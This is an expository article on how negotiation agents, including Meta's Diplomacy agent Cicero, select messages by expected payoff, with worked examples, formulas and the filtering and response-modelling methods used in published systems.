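# Filtering candidate messages by expected payoff in multi-agent negotiation

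## Choosing a message by its expected payoff

In a negotiation, two or more parties with partly conflicting interests try to agree on a price, a division of goods or a plan of joint action. A party that negotiates in ordinary language has to decide what to say at each turn. One way to decide is to filter candidate messages by expected payoff. An agent drafts several messages, predicts how the other parties would respond to each, estimates how well it would come out of the negotiation as a result, and sends a message that scores well. The agents are computer programs, and most now run on a language model (a system that generates text after training on a large body of human writing). The agent choosing the message is the sender, and the party who receives it is the recipient.

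### Reservation values and payoffs

Each party to a negotiation knows things that the others don't, and usually the most important is its reservation value, the worst deal it would accept rather than walk away. The Program on Negotiation at Harvard derives this value from a party's alternatives. The party lists what it could do if the talks failed, values each option, and takes the value of the best one as the least it should accept. Sebenius points out in *BATNAs in Negotiation* (a BATNA is a "best alternative to a negotiated agreement") that any deal both sides can accept must fall in the range that both prefer to their alternatives, and that sometimes there is no such range.

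In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models play a small bargaining game over one item that costs the seller 43 to produce, with a buyer whose budget is 63. Neither side knows the other's figure. Any price strictly between the two leaves both better off, so they have 20 units of gain to divide, though neither knows the total. A party's payoff is its gain from the final outcome, expressed as a number. The seller's payoff is the price minus 43, the buyer's is 63 minus the price, and both get zero if they reach no deal.

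A turn in such a game has a formal part and a verbal part. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a price negotiation benchmark in which the agent chooses a decision (offer, accept or reject), a price if the decision is an offer, and a natural-language message. The payoff depends only on the agreed price, or on the failure to agree on one. A price becomes binding once the other side accepts it, but the message sent with it, such as "this is honestly the best I can do", commits neither side to anything.

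### How a message that binds nobody can be worth something

Economists call such messages cheap talk, which Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, defined as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable communication". According to Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, talk affects payoffs only indirectly, through people's responses to it. They consider it a verbal confusion to conclude that cheap talk is worthless to the sender.

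Their first example shows the whole mechanism. A company, Rayco, wants to hire Sally for one of two jobs, and only Sally knows whether her ability is high or low. If it is high, the demanding job gives her a payoff of 2 and Rayco 1, and the undemanding job gives both of them 0. If it is low, the demanding job gives both 0, and the undemanding one gives Sally 1 and Rayco 3. Rayco starts out thinking the two cases equally likely. With nothing else to go on it does best by offering the undemanding job (an average of 1.5 for Rayco, against 0.5), and a high-ability Sally ends up with 0. If instead she says "my ability is high" and Rayco believes her, she gets 2. So the sentence is worth 2 to her, and every bit of that comes from a change in what Rayco believes and then does. (Had a low-ability Sally also wanted the demanding job, the sentence would tell Rayco nothing, and it would be worth nothing.)

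To value a message, a sender therefore has to look beyond its text and estimate what the recipient would do after hearing it, compared with after hearing something else. Two drafts that lead to the same behaviour from then on are worth the same, even if they differ in every word.

Field evidence suggests that free text matters in real bargaining. On 23 May 2016, eBay Germany started letting people on its desktop site attach a message to a price offer, while people on the mobile app could still send only the number. *Communication, Learning, and Bargaining Breakdown* (Backus, Blake and colleagues, 2023) used this as a natural experiment and found that the rate of failed bargaining fell by 14% among compliers, meaning the users whose behaviour the new feature changed. People took up the feature at once, but the effect took time to appear, so it looks as though what people wrote made a difference,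 and not just the presence of a text box. The paper's text analysis is consistent with repeat players learning how to use messages. An earlier version, *Communication and Bargaining Breakdown*, also reported that experienced sellers' messaging strategies correlate with successful bargaining, though this doesn't show that the strategies caused the success. Nor does a fall in breakdowns show which side got the better price.

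### Draft, predict, score, select

The procedure has four steps. The sender drafts a set of candidate messages, any of which it could send at this point. For each candidate it predicts the possible responses and how likely each one is. It scores the candidate by averaging its own payoff over those responses, with the likelier responses counting for more. Then it selects. In symbols, the sender chooses

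$$m^{*} = \arg\max_{m \in M} \; \sum_{r} P(r \mid h, m)\, V(h, m, r)$$

Here $M$ is the set of drafts and $m$ is one of them. The history $h$ is everything the sender knows now: the offers and messages so far, together with its own private information. A response $r$ is something the recipient might do next, such as accepting, refusing or naming another price. $P(r \mid h, m)$ is the probability of that response given the history and the message. The sender never observes this probability, so it uses a response model, which predicts how the recipient will act or reply. $V(h, m, r)$ is the payoff the sender can expect from the final outcome after sending $m$ and receiving $r$. The sum over $r$ is the expected payoff of the message, and "arg max" means the $m$ with the largest sum.

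If the response ends the talks, $V$ is the agreed price minus the cost, or zero if there is no deal. If the talks continue, $V$ is a forecast of the eventual payoff, which some systems make by simulating the rest of the conversation. $V$ depends on the message, as $P$ does, because a message can affect more than the next reply. For example, a seller who insists that 60 is their lowest price and is refused may find it harder to get 55 than a seller who never made that claim.

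One can see all four steps without any language at all in a freight-price tournament that de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026), in *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, ran between different kinds of negotiating software. One of their entrants takes seven evenly spaced prices as its candidates. It makes 24 random guesses at the other side's hidden reservation value, starting from that side's last offer, and the share of guesses under which a price would be acceptable becomes that price's probability of acceptance. It multiplies through, adds the value of continuing after a refusal, and offers the price with the highest total, unless the other side's standing offer is already worth at least as much, in which case it accepts. (So "say nothing further and take the deal" is one of the options under comparison, which is easy to forget when one thinks only about messages.)

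Language-model negotiators choose among sentences instead of prices. In Liu and colleagues' system, one model drafts candidate messages, five by default, and a second model simulates the opponent. The system then sends the candidate with the highest simulated reward.

### A seller with three drafts

In this example, the seller with a cost of 43 has three drafts ready. We assume for now that a refusal ends the talks and leaves the seller with nothing. The acceptance probabilities below are invented for illustration.

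| Candidate message | Gain if the buyer accepts | Probability that the buyer accepts | Expected gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "60 is my lowest" | 17 | 0.40 | 6.80 |
| "I can do 55" | 12 | 0.70 | 8.40 |
| "50 today" | 7 | 0.95 | 6.65 |

The seller sends "I can do 55" because it has the highest product of profit and probability, although it offers neither the most profitable deal nor the most likely one. The first draft contains a false statement, since the seller would take anything above 43. The calculation penalises this only if it lowers the 0.40 probability of a deal.

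The choice depends heavily on numbers that the seller has to guess. At a price of 60, the expected gain is 17 times the probability of acceptance, which exceeds 8.4 when that probability is above 8.4/17, or about 49.4%. If the buyer would accept "60 is my lowest" more often than that, the seller should have said it, and an estimate of 40% has cost the seller money. Errors of ten percentage points are not unusual when guessing how a stranger will react to one sentence.

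The assumption that a refusal is worth zero matters too. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues write the score of an offer as the chance of acceptance times the value of the deal, plus the chance of refusal times the value of continuing. Suppose a second buyer stands ready to pay 49, so that a refusal leaves the seller with a gain of 6 instead of nothing. "60 is my lowest" now scores 6.8 + 0.6 × 6 = 10.4, and "I can do 55" scores 8.4 + 0.3 × 6 = 10.2. The seller switches to the bolder message although its beliefs about the first buyer haven't changed at all. (The seller's reservation value has risen from 43 to 49, so this is the familiar advice that a good alternative lets you bargain harder, with arithmetic attached.)

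A third way to get a different answer is to predict only the opponent's most likely response. *EpiAgent* (2026) describes a language-model bargainer whose prompt contains the product, the offers so far, the agent's current belief about its opponent and the message it proposes to send. The model is instructed to take the opponent's perspective and output the single most likely response, but the formula needs the probability of each possible response. Suppose that the buyer would accept 55 with probability 0.55 instead of 0.70. Acceptance is still the most likely response, so a seller who considered only that response would value the message at the full 12 and send it, even though its expected gain is 6.6, now the lowest of the three messages.

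### Picking the top message or dropping the bad ones

The formula selects the candidate with the highest score. Liu and colleagues use this method, called best-of-N, on a set of N drawn candidates. A sender can also use the scores only to reject low-scoring candidates, then choose among the rest on other grounds, such as which one reads most like something a person would write. This rejection step is called a value filter. The best-known example is in Cicero, the agent that Meta built in 2022 to play the board game Diplomacy against people.

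A filter that rejects any draft scoring below 6.7 removes "50 today" from the seller's three drafts and leaves the other two. If the seller then picks one of those two at random, its expected payoff is 7.6, compared with 7.28 for a random choice among all three and 8.4 for choosing the top one.

A filter gives up some expected payoff, but it depends less on the accuracy of the response model. To pick the best message, the sender has to trust the scores at the top of the list, where two candidates may differ by less than the error in either estimate. A filter only needs scores accurate enough to separate poor messages from tolerable ones. It also leaves tone and relevance to the language model, which probably handles them better than a payoff estimate would. A designer who has little confidence in the response model should therefore prefer the filter.

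### Why select at the moment of speaking

Without a payoff filter, a language model trained on the messages of human negotiators will sound right and bargain about as well as the people it copies. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues had nearly 13 million messages from 40,408 human games to learn from when they built Cicero. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, they note that standard training would teach the model to imitate those messages but not to outperform them. They also list strategic blunders in messages among the mistakes that dialogue models make in this game.

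If human sellers in the training data use the three drafted messages equally often, a model that imitates them faithfully does too. Its expected payoff is then 7.28, the same as for a random choice, even though it could have sent the message with an expected payoff of 8.4. A designer can improve on this by steering the model towards imitating strong players (Cicero's dialogue model took the player's rating as one of its inputs), but the model still has no basis for choosing the better message in a particular negotiation.

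Another option is to train the agent in advance to win by having it play against copies of itself. This has worked very well in chess and Go. In games with cooperation it can fail, because the copies may settle on conventions that no human shares. Bakhtin and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents trained this way did well at their task but communicated in a language nobody could interpret.

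Liu and colleagues also argue against any fixed policy, where a policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. They prove that in their negotiation games no single policy is best against every opponent. For example, "60 is my lowest" is the right message for a buyer who will readily pay 60, but the wrong one for a buyer who leaves at anything over 50. They also prove that for any fixed policy, some opponent holds it to a tiny fraction of the achievable payoff, but this is a worst case over all conceivable opponents, including unrealistic ones who would make a deal only on hearing one exact phrase. Their experiment is more persuasive evidence that the problem arises in practice. They gave language models seven bargaining instructions, among them "cunning", "desperate", "fairness valuing" and "tit-for-tat", played them against each other, and found that none was consistently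 best.

Showing the model its own record also didn't help much. When two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, bargained for 20 rounds with the history in view, their results mostly stayed flat. A newer model might do better, but the case for an explicit selection step doesn't depend on this result. Choosing each message just before sending it lets the sender use what it has learned about the recipient during the conversation, and a policy that ignores this information earns less money whenever the information matters.

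### The rules of Diplomacy

Much of the research on messages and payoffs uses Diplomacy, a game for seven players. Each player commands units and tries to move them into supply centres. A player who controls a majority of the centres wins. If the remaining players agree to a draw or the game reaches a turn limit, scores depend on the position at that point. Each turn begins with a negotiation period, in which players talk privately in pairs about anything they like. Then all players simultaneously choose one order for each of their units. Instead of moving, a unit can support another unit, including one that belongs to another player, so players need each other and mostly negotiate over support. Agreements are not binding, so a player can promise to support a neighbour and then attack them in the same turn.

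The four steps carry over to Diplomacy, but each of them gets harder. The recipient responds with a set of orders instead of an "accept", and the sender sees those orders only after committing to its own. Five other players, who never saw the message, move at the same time, so $r$ has to stand for what everybody does, and the probability of each combination depends on private conversations that the sender can't read. The seller could compute its gain by subtracting 43, but a Diplomacy player who ends the turn with one more centre and one more enemy has to estimate how the rest of the game will go.

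## Generating the candidate messages

A sender can only choose from the messages it has drafted. If the seller with a cost of 43 had drafted "60 is my lowest" and "50 today" but not "I can do 55", the best score would have been 6.80 instead of 8.40, and a better response model could not have made up the difference.

### How large the pool has to be

Suppose each draft independently has a one-in-ten chance of being good. A pool of $N$ drafts then contains at least one good draft with probability $1 - 0.9^{N}$. That is 41% for five drafts (the default in Liu and colleagues' system), 57% for eight (the number Cicero's value filter compares) and 96% for thirty.

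Assuming that the drafts are independent is optimistic. If each draft after the first instead has a 60% chance of just rewording an earlier one, a later draft adds something new and good only 4% of the time, and the pool contains a good draft with probability $1 - 0.9 \times 0.96^{N-1}$.

| Drafts in the pool | Chance of a good one, all independent | Chance of a good one, 60% rewordings |
| --- | --- | --- |
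| 5 | 41% | 24% |
| 8 | 57% | 32% |
| 30 | 96% | 72% |

Thirty drafts of the second kind are worth about twelve independent ones, though the sender still has to generate and score all thirty.

In the worst case, a model writes the same message every time it faces a given situation. If that message is good in one negotiation out of ten, then 10% of drafts are good on average, but the chance of finding a good one stays at 10% however many drafts the sender generates. So a designer can't work out how much a bigger pool would help from the share of good drafts across many negotiations alone.

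### Why repeated drafts come out alike

Current language models are prone to this problem. After the initial training on text, developers train them further, partly on human ratings of their answers. According to *PRISM* (2026), models show mode collapse after this further training, in which their output concentrates on a few familiar meanings. Repeated sampling produces the same outputs again, and rare but stronger ones become harder to find. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the collapse to typicality bias, the tendency of human raters to prefer text that sounds familiar.

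*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports, from earlier work, that after such training, the answers to 40 to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA (a test about common misconceptions) all had the same meaning. Factual questions tend to have a single answer, so the rate for bargaining messages may well be lower. But the same earlier work found that models kept their variety through training on example answers and lost it in the later training on preferences, so the type of question can't fully explain the lack of variety.

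An obvious remedy is to raise the temperature, a setting that gives less likely words a better chance. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) examines why such sampling rules often fail to recover meaningful variety, and warns that raw variety is misleading when many outputs are poor. For example, by the arithmetic above, if a higher temperature removed every rewording but halved the share of good drafts to one in twenty, a pool of eight would contain a good one 34% of the time, barely better than the 32% in the table.

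### Asking for drafts that differ

Another remedy is to request several drafts in a single prompt. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that the models fail to reproduce a spread of answers over separate calls but can describe that spread when asked directly, which is a reason to expect this remedy to work. In a technique called verbalized sampling, the prompt asks for several responses together with the probability of each.

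A negotiator that computes its own scores has little use for those probabilities, and they may not add much variety either. In tests on simple questions, *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as, or worse than, a plain request for many answers. With a small Llama model, 100 answers covered 92.4% of the possibilities under the plain request and 93.8% with probabilities added. With GPT-4o, coverage fell from 92.8% to 87.2% when probabilities were added. Both models are old, but a designer might as well start with the simpler prompt.

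There is less direct evidence from negotiation. Liu and colleagues had the model list five strategies and write one draft for each. This method earned more than independent sampling in 11 of 12 comparisons, though some were very close. They also measured how much the drafts differed, in two ways. The first converts each draft into an embedding (a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning near each other) and takes one minus the average similarity between pairs. The second is the standard deviation of the proposed prices. Listing strategies produced more varied drafts than independent sampling did.

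The price measure is probably the more informative of the two. A message pleading poverty and one boasting about a rival offer differ greatly in meaning, but if both ask for 55 and the buyer would respond to them in the same way, the second adds nothing to the pool. Two messages that differ only in price have nearly identical text but may lead to very different deals.

### Choosing the move before the words

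If the useful variety lies mostly in the moves, the agent can choose a move first and then word it. *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2018) describes a bargaining agent built this way. The researchers collected 6,682 conversations in which people haggled over items from 1,402 Craigslist ads.

In one example, a buyer calls $275 a little high for a ten-year-old television and suggests $150. The agent's first component, a parser made of simple keyword rules, reduces this message to a coarse dialogue act, propose(150). The second component, the manager, then picks the next act, such as counter(245), using only the sequence of acts and the scenario. It chooses from fewer than ten types of act, plus a rounded price.

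The third component, the generator, turns the act into a sentence. It searches a store of human utterances with the prices blanked out ("How about [price]?"), keeps those that performed the same act, and ranks them by how closely their original context resembles the current conversation. It then samples one from the top of the ranking so the agent doesn't always use the same phrase. The generator uses the whole conversation because an act such as "inform" doesn't include the answer to the buyer's question.

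The separation matters most when a designer trains the agent for payoff. He et al. used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards behaviour that earned a high reward. The reward was 1 for a deal at the agent's target price, 0 for a deal halfway between the listing price and the buyer's target, and −1 for no deal. When they trained a model that chose individual words, its three most frequent sentences made up 81.6% of everything it wrote. People who bargained with it rated its human-likeness 1.7 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for the version that chose acts and 4.3 for human partners.

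Neither version negotiated well. Both averaged a utility of 1.00, but that figure must cover only completed deals, because the word-level agent closed 31% of its negotiations and the act-level agent 22%. If every failure counts as −1, as it did in training, the averages are −0.38 for words and −0.56 for acts. A third version learned which act to choose but set prices by a hand-written rule (split the difference). It closed 75% of its negotiations at a utility of 0.23, which averages about −0.08 with failures included, and people rated it 3.6. The trained agents had learned to insist on their price because the simulated partner in training usually gave in after a few turns, but this annoyed real people. Separating moves from words kept the language presentable but did not protect against a bad response model.

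Researchers still use both the method and the data. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), the price-negotiation benchmark from Zhang and colleagues, the simulated opponent's decision and price are fixed before a language model words the message. The prompt includes cues for sentiment and strategy, and an instruction not to change the action or add new information. *STRETCH the Boundaries* (2026) trains a buyer on the Craigslist data and bases the reward for each candidate reply on simulated continuations.

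### How Cicero learned to write from a plan

Cicero also chooses a plan before it writes. Its plan, called an intent, describes what the two players will do on the board, whereas an act such as counter(245) describes what the message does in the conversation. Bakhtin and colleagues define the intent of a message as the most likely actions of sender and recipient, in this turn and several later ones, if they exchange no further messages. Cicero's language model then writes the message from the intent, the board and the conversation, without using stored sentences.

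Training the model to do this required human messages labeled with their intents, which nobody had recorded. The players' actual orders at the end of the turn are a poor substitute, because the sender may have been lying or a later message may have changed the plan. Bakhtin and colleagues instead trained a separate model to predict orders from conversations and used its predictions as labels.

To label each message, the researchers cut the conversation off right after it, so that later changes of plan couldn't influence the label. They then added two invented messages, one from each player to the other, saying "I've entered those orders", which led the model to predict orders as if the two had agreed. When predicting the recipient's orders, they also hid the recipient's conversations with everyone else.

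To reduce the effect of lies on the labelling model, they removed the most deceptive-looking 5% of turns from its training data. They identified these turns by estimating how likely a player was to open the next turn with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn".

They tested the labels on 194 messages that they had marked by hand with the orders mentioned in the text. For example, "Can you move Munich to Burgundy?" corresponds to an order for the army in Munich to move to Burgundy. A simple baseline predicted the marked orders for 77% of the messages. Starting from a model already trained on Diplomacy conversations raised this to 87%, adding the invented agreements raised it to 93%, and removing deceptive turns raised it to 97%. The last gain amounts to about eight messages. The test also doesn't measure how good the labels are for messages that mention no definite order, which players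 often send.

### Choosing an intent during play

An intent consists of an action for the sender and an action for the recipient. For the sender, Cicero uses the action it currently plans to play. For the recipient, it looks for the action that would be best for Cicero among those the recipient might plausibly take.

Bakhtin and colleagues count an action as plausible if two models each give it at least a tenth of the probability of their most likely action. The first model predicts what the recipient will do, based on both what people usually play and what would benefit the recipient. The second predicts what a person in Cicero's position would propose in a message at this point. Among the actions that are plausible under both models, Cicero chooses the one with the highest expected value for itself, assuming that it carries out its own planned action. If there are none, it chooses the most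 likely proposal from the second model.

Suppose (with invented numbers) that both models give a neighbour a 40% chance of holding still, a 5% chance of supporting Cicero's attack and a 1% chance of abandoning a supply centre to Cicero. The cut-off is 4%. Cicero would gain most from the abandoned centre, but the probability of that action is below the cut-off, so the intent contains the support instead, and Cicero writes a message asking for it. Cicero therefore selects among plans by expected payoff before it writes any messages.

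The intent visibly affects the text. In one of the paper's examples, Cicero plays England. When the intent is for England to land an army in Belgium with French help, Cicero writes to France, "Mind supporting Edi - Bel?" (Edinburgh to Belgium). When the intent is for France to take Belgium instead, Cicero offers support. In a third version, the intent is for England to land in Norway and send a fleet against Russia. Cicero asks Russia whether an army in Norway would be a problem and doesn't mention the fleet.

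All drafts for one message share the same intent, so they differ in wording, tone and how much they reveal. These differences arise because Cicero samples each word at random from the smallest set of likely words whose probabilities add up to 90%. Because the drafts share an intent, Cicero relies on its planning step to have already found the right move, whereas Liu and colleagues' system looks for a variety of moves in its pool of drafts.

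### What the intents added

Two expert players rated unfiltered messages from three versions of the model in 126 game situations. Both experts co-wrote the paper but didn't know which version had produced each message. They had picked interesting situations, so the ratings may not match those for an ordinary turn.

| Information given to the model | Consistent with the board | Consistent with the plan | High quality |
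| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conversation only | 62% | 76% | 21% |
| Conversation and board | 84% | 83% | 29% |
| Conversation, board and intent | 87% | 93% | 37% |

The share of messages consistent with the plan rose from 76% to 93%, and the share rated high quality rose from 21% to 37%, but the intents account for only part of this. Adding the board state to the model's input produced about 7 of the 17 points gained in consistency and about half of the gain in quality. The intents then raised the high-quality share from 29% to 37%, a difference of ten messages out of 126, which could be partly luck. Even a model with no access to the plan wrote messages consistent with it about three times out of four, presumably because many messages are vague enough to fit almost any plan.

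Raising the share of good drafts, like enlarging the pool, makes it more likely that the pool contains a good one. If the drafts were independent and "good" meant that the experts rated them "high quality", a pool of three would contain at least one good draft 51% of the time when 21% of drafts are good, and 75% of the time when 37% are.

Orders can't express everything a negotiator might want to do with a message. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that their intents gave Cicero little control over asking questions, explaining its actions or revealing information strategically. They considered richer intents that would specify a tone or the actions of third parties. Such intents are harder to label in human messages and harder for the planning step to choose, with a greater risk of asking the language model for something unlike its training data.

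### Removing nonsense before scoring

Even when given an intent, the model often wrote messages that contradicted earlier ones, referred to moves that never happened or proposed impossible moves. Cicero sent an average of 128 messages per game, and a nonsensical one could lose it an ally. It therefore ran its drafts through filters unrelated to payoff.

The largest filter is a set of 16 classifiers, each trained to tell real human messages from faulty ones. To produce the faulty messages, Bakhtin and colleagues swapped names (such as Paris for Picardy), deleted recent messages so that a real reply became a non sequitur, and replaced half of a message with text from a weak model that had no access to the board. Some classifiers specialise in known weak points of the language model, such as counting, negation and whatever follows the word "because". If any classifier's estimated probability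 of nonsense exceeds its threshold, Cicero discards the draft.

On 362 messages that experts had labelled, the set caught 83% of the nonsense. On the 1,448 messages used to tune the thresholds, of which 348 were nonsense, it caught 90% of the nonsense but also rejected roughly 600 of the 1,100 sensible messages. It rejected 63% of all messages in that sample, so the model has to write 2.72 drafts on average for one to pass. In tournament play the rejection rate was 53%, or about 2.1 drafts for each one that passed.

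A second filter checks whether a draft fits the intent. A model estimates the probability that Cicero will play its planned action given the conversation so far, first without the draft and then with it. If the draft lowers the probability by more than 0.005, Cicero discards it. For instance, if Cicero plans to move to Belgium, a draft that promises to stay out of Belgium would lower the probability.

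Bakhtin and colleagues tuned this check on 1,013 messages, only 20 of which contradicted their intent. It caught 13 of those (65%) but also rejected about 240 of the others (24%). In live games it removed 19% of drafts. An expert who reviewed five games that Cicero played against itself judged that most of the rejected messages weren't clear contradictions, but thought the conversation was better without them.

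The check doesn't catch messages that openly announce Cicero's plan to the player it is about to attack. Announcing the plan raises the probability that the model assigns to the planned action, so the message passes. Catching this kind of mistake requires an estimate of payoff, which the value filter provides.

### The bias towards short, vague messages

Discarding half of the sensible drafts at random would only use more computing time, because the model can write more. It's worse if the filter mostly discards one kind of message. A proposal that names four provinces and two fleets has many more places for an error than "ok" does, so a strict filter could leave the sender with safe messages that don't persuade anyone to act.

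Bakhtin and colleagues measured this bias by tracking the median length of the labelled messages that passed each classifier at different thresholds, and the share of those messages that mentioned game-specific names or numbers. For comparison, they tried a simple filter that rejects any message containing a word whose probability under the language model is too low. At settings strict enough to catch most nonsense, this filter lowered both measures. Most of the classifiers trained on filled-in blanks lowered neither, which is a good reason to prefer them.

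With the complete set, the median length fell by 7.3%. Among messages of at least 30 characters it fell by only 1.7%, so the bias seems to be mainly toward letting very short messages through. Cicero has a separate rule that blocks a message of under 20 characters if it would be the first to that recipient in the turn, or if the previous one was also that short, because dull messages tend to lead to more dull messages. The rule caught 10% of a sample of 1,330 raw drafts. The intent check may also help, since the expert called some of the messages it removed "generic waffle".

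Length and names are rough proxies, since a message can name three provinces without proposing anything, and a median can stay the same while the most elaborate plans disappear. A better test would measure whether the filters raise or lower the sender's payoff, but the simulated games that Bakhtin and colleagues ran don't settle this. In those games, one Cicero playing against six agents that imitate human players averaged 32.0% of the score, where an equal share is 14.3%. It averaged 35.8% without the nonsense classifiers and 35.5% without intents or any filters.

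According to Bakhtin and colleagues, the filters appear harmful in these results because the imitating agents react to how many messages they receive and hardly at all to the content, and an agent without filters sends more. Against six copies of Cicero, removing the intents and filters made no detectable difference (14.5% against 14.3%). The case for both therefore rests on the expert ratings, because the simulated recipients didn't respond to messages as people do.

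## Predicting how recipients will respond

The imitating agents in Cicero's test games hardly reacted to the content of messages. A sender that used one of them as its response model would therefore give nearly the same score to every draft, good or bad. To choose among messages, a sender needs predictions that change with the message as a real recipient's behaviour would.

### Imitating human recipients

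The most direct way to build a response model is to train it to predict what people did next in records of human negotiations. Cicero's imitation model takes in the board, the recent orders and the conversations that one player can see. It outputs the orders each player is likely to give for this turn and the next few. To predict the effect of a message, Cicero appends it to the conversation and runs the model again.

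This approach copes with slang, hints and half-promises without anyone having to define them. But the model learns which words and actions occur together rather than what would happen if a sender chose to write those words. Bakhtin and colleagues call pure imitation brittle, especially because the model may pick up spurious correlations between dialogue and actions.

In an invented example, half of the neighbours in the training data are friendly and give support 80% of the time, and the other half are hostile and give it 10% of the time, whatever messages they receive. Players write "thanks for the support!" to 60% of their friendly neighbours and 10% of their hostile ones. Support then follows 70% of the messages that contain the phrase and 32% of those that don't. A model that learned only this pattern would rate the phrase very highly, although the phrase has no effect.

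A model that also takes the earlier conversation as input can often distinguish friendly pairs from hostile ones, and the better it does this, the smaller the false effect. It can't correct for influences on the human writer that left no trace in the input, such as a private plan or a hunch about the neighbour. More games of the same kind would make the estimates of 70% and 32% more precise but wouldn't narrow the gap between them.

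Imitation is also unreliable for requests that people rarely make. Few players ask an opponent to give up a supply centre for nothing, so the data contain few refusals of that request. A model could easily predict that the recipient will comply, though a person would see at once that complying is against the recipient's interests.

### Adding the recipient's interests

Cicero corrects its imitation model with piKL, an algorithm that assumes each player seeks a high expected value but stays near what people usually do. The imitation model's prediction serves as the anchor policy. For each player, piKL looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

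$$U(\pi) = \sum_{a} \pi(a)\,Q(a) \;-\; \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \tau)$$

Here $\pi(a)$ is the probability that the player takes action $a$, $Q(a)$ is the expected value of that action to the player, and $\tau$ is the anchor policy. The anchor strength $\lambda$ sets the cost of departing from the anchor. The last term contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

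$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \tau) = \sum_{a} \pi(a) \ln \frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}$$

It is zero when the two policies are identical, and it grows as $\pi$ puts more weight on actions that are unlikely under $\tau$. The policy with the highest $U$ has a simple form:

$$\pi(a) = \frac{\tau(a)\, e^{Q(a)/\lambda}}{\sum_{b} \tau(b)\, e^{Q(b)/\lambda}}$$

In words, piKL multiplies the anchor probability of each action by $e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

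For example, suppose a recipient can either support the sender or attack. The anchor gives support a probability of 0.8 and attack 0.2. The recipient's expected share of the final score is 0.15 if it supports and 0.20 if it attacks (an average player gets one seventh, about 0.14). At $\lambda = 0.05$, support has a weight of $0.8 \times e^{3} = 16.07$ and attack has a weight of $0.2 \times e^{4} = 10.92$. The probability of support is therefore 16.07/26.99, or about 0.60.

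| Anchor strength λ | Factor by which the odds of attack rise | Predicted chance of support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.78 |
| 0.05 | 2.7 | 0.60 |
| 0.01 | 148 | 0.03 |

As λ rises, the prediction shifts from almost pure self-interest to almost pure imitation. One can read λ as the gain in value that multiplies a player's odds of choosing the better action by about 2.7. Attacking here gains 0.05, which equals λ in the middle row, so the odds of attacking there are multiplied by about 2.7.

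The result at $\lambda = 0.05$ is a compromise between the two aims. The 60/40 mixture gives the recipient a $U$ of 0.165, compared with 0.160 for following the anchor exactly and 0.120 for attacking every time, where the penalty outweighs the extra value.

A full calculation takes many such steps because the value of each player's actions depends on what the others do. In each round, piKL computes these values against the other players' average policies so far, applies the formula to every player, and averages the result into its running prediction, with round $t$ counting for $1/t$ of the new average. Cicero runs 256 rounds for each opponent (with seven players there are further complications). The averages provably converge to an equilibrium, in which no player could raise their own $U$ by changing policy alone.

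According to Bakhtin and colleagues, piKL with a suitable λ predicts the play of strong humans in chess, Go, the card game Hanabi and Diplomacy better than imitation alone does. This result supports the assumption that people weigh habit against advantage. It is weaker evidence of how people respond to messages, since chess and Go players don't negotiate.

### What a message can change

In piKL, a message changes the anchor but not the value function. For example, the recipient's anchor might assign a 50% probability to support without a message and 80% after a draft that asks for it.

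| Anchor strength λ | Chance of support without the message | Chance of support with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.78 |
| 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The message adds 30 points or more in the first two rows but only about two points in the last. A recipient who cares mostly about the outcome will attack regardless of what the sender writes.

Bakhtin and colleagues deliberately restricted the role of messages in this way. A single network trained to estimate the final score directly from the conversation might learn, for instance, that winning players write cheerful messages, and then rate cheerful messages highly. That error can't arise in the same way when a message can affect the estimate only by changing what the recipient is expected to do.

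They describe this as a partial solution, and the phrase "thanks for the support!" shows why. The anchor still comes from imitation, so the phrase would still raise the anchor's probability of support from 32% to 70%. If attacking is worth 0.05 more to the recipient than supporting and λ is 0.01, the predicted probability of support rises only from about 0.3% to 1.5%, and the false effect hardly matters. But if support and attack are worth the same to the recipient, the formula returns the anchor unchanged, including the false effect. The protection is therefore weakest for nearly indifferent recipients, who are the ones a message is most likely to sway and for whom a sender would most want it.

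The same calculation lets Cicero respond to what others write. In an example from the paper, Cicero plays France and proposes a truce to England. When England agrees to leave the Channel if France's fleet withdraws, Cicero predicts with 85% probability that England will leave, and pulls back its fleet. When England instead replies that it can't trust France, Cicero predicts an attack with about 90% probability and keeps its forces on the coast. If England would gain a lot by breaking its promise, the values shift the prediction towards a broken promise, without Cicero explicitly judging whether the message is a lie.

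### Recipients of unknown type

The sender doesn't know which λ fits a particular stranger, so Cicero uses six values from 0.001 to 0.3, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale, and treats them as equally likely. For the recipient with the 80/20 anchor, one step with each value gives chances of support from nearly zero to 0.77, with an average of 0.32. Bakhtin and colleagues wanted plans that would hold up whether or not the other players kept close to their word.

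The researchers also adjusted λ to the situation. On the first turn, Cicero multiplies every λ by ten so that its predictions more closely match the variety of human openings. In the example, that would raise the average from 0.32 to 0.59. Cicero also raises λ when the value of the position is very uncertain, because the researchers had the informal impression that people are then less sensitive to small differences in value. These are sensible guesses, but a prediction that can change this much with a tuning choice doesn't precisely measure what a recipient will do.

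piKL has other weak points. An action with zero probability under the anchor keeps zero probability however valuable it is, and Cicero considers only 35 actions per player. It also reasons about dialogue only in terms of the current turn's actions, so it can't predict that a broken promise today will make an ally refuse help in three turns' time.

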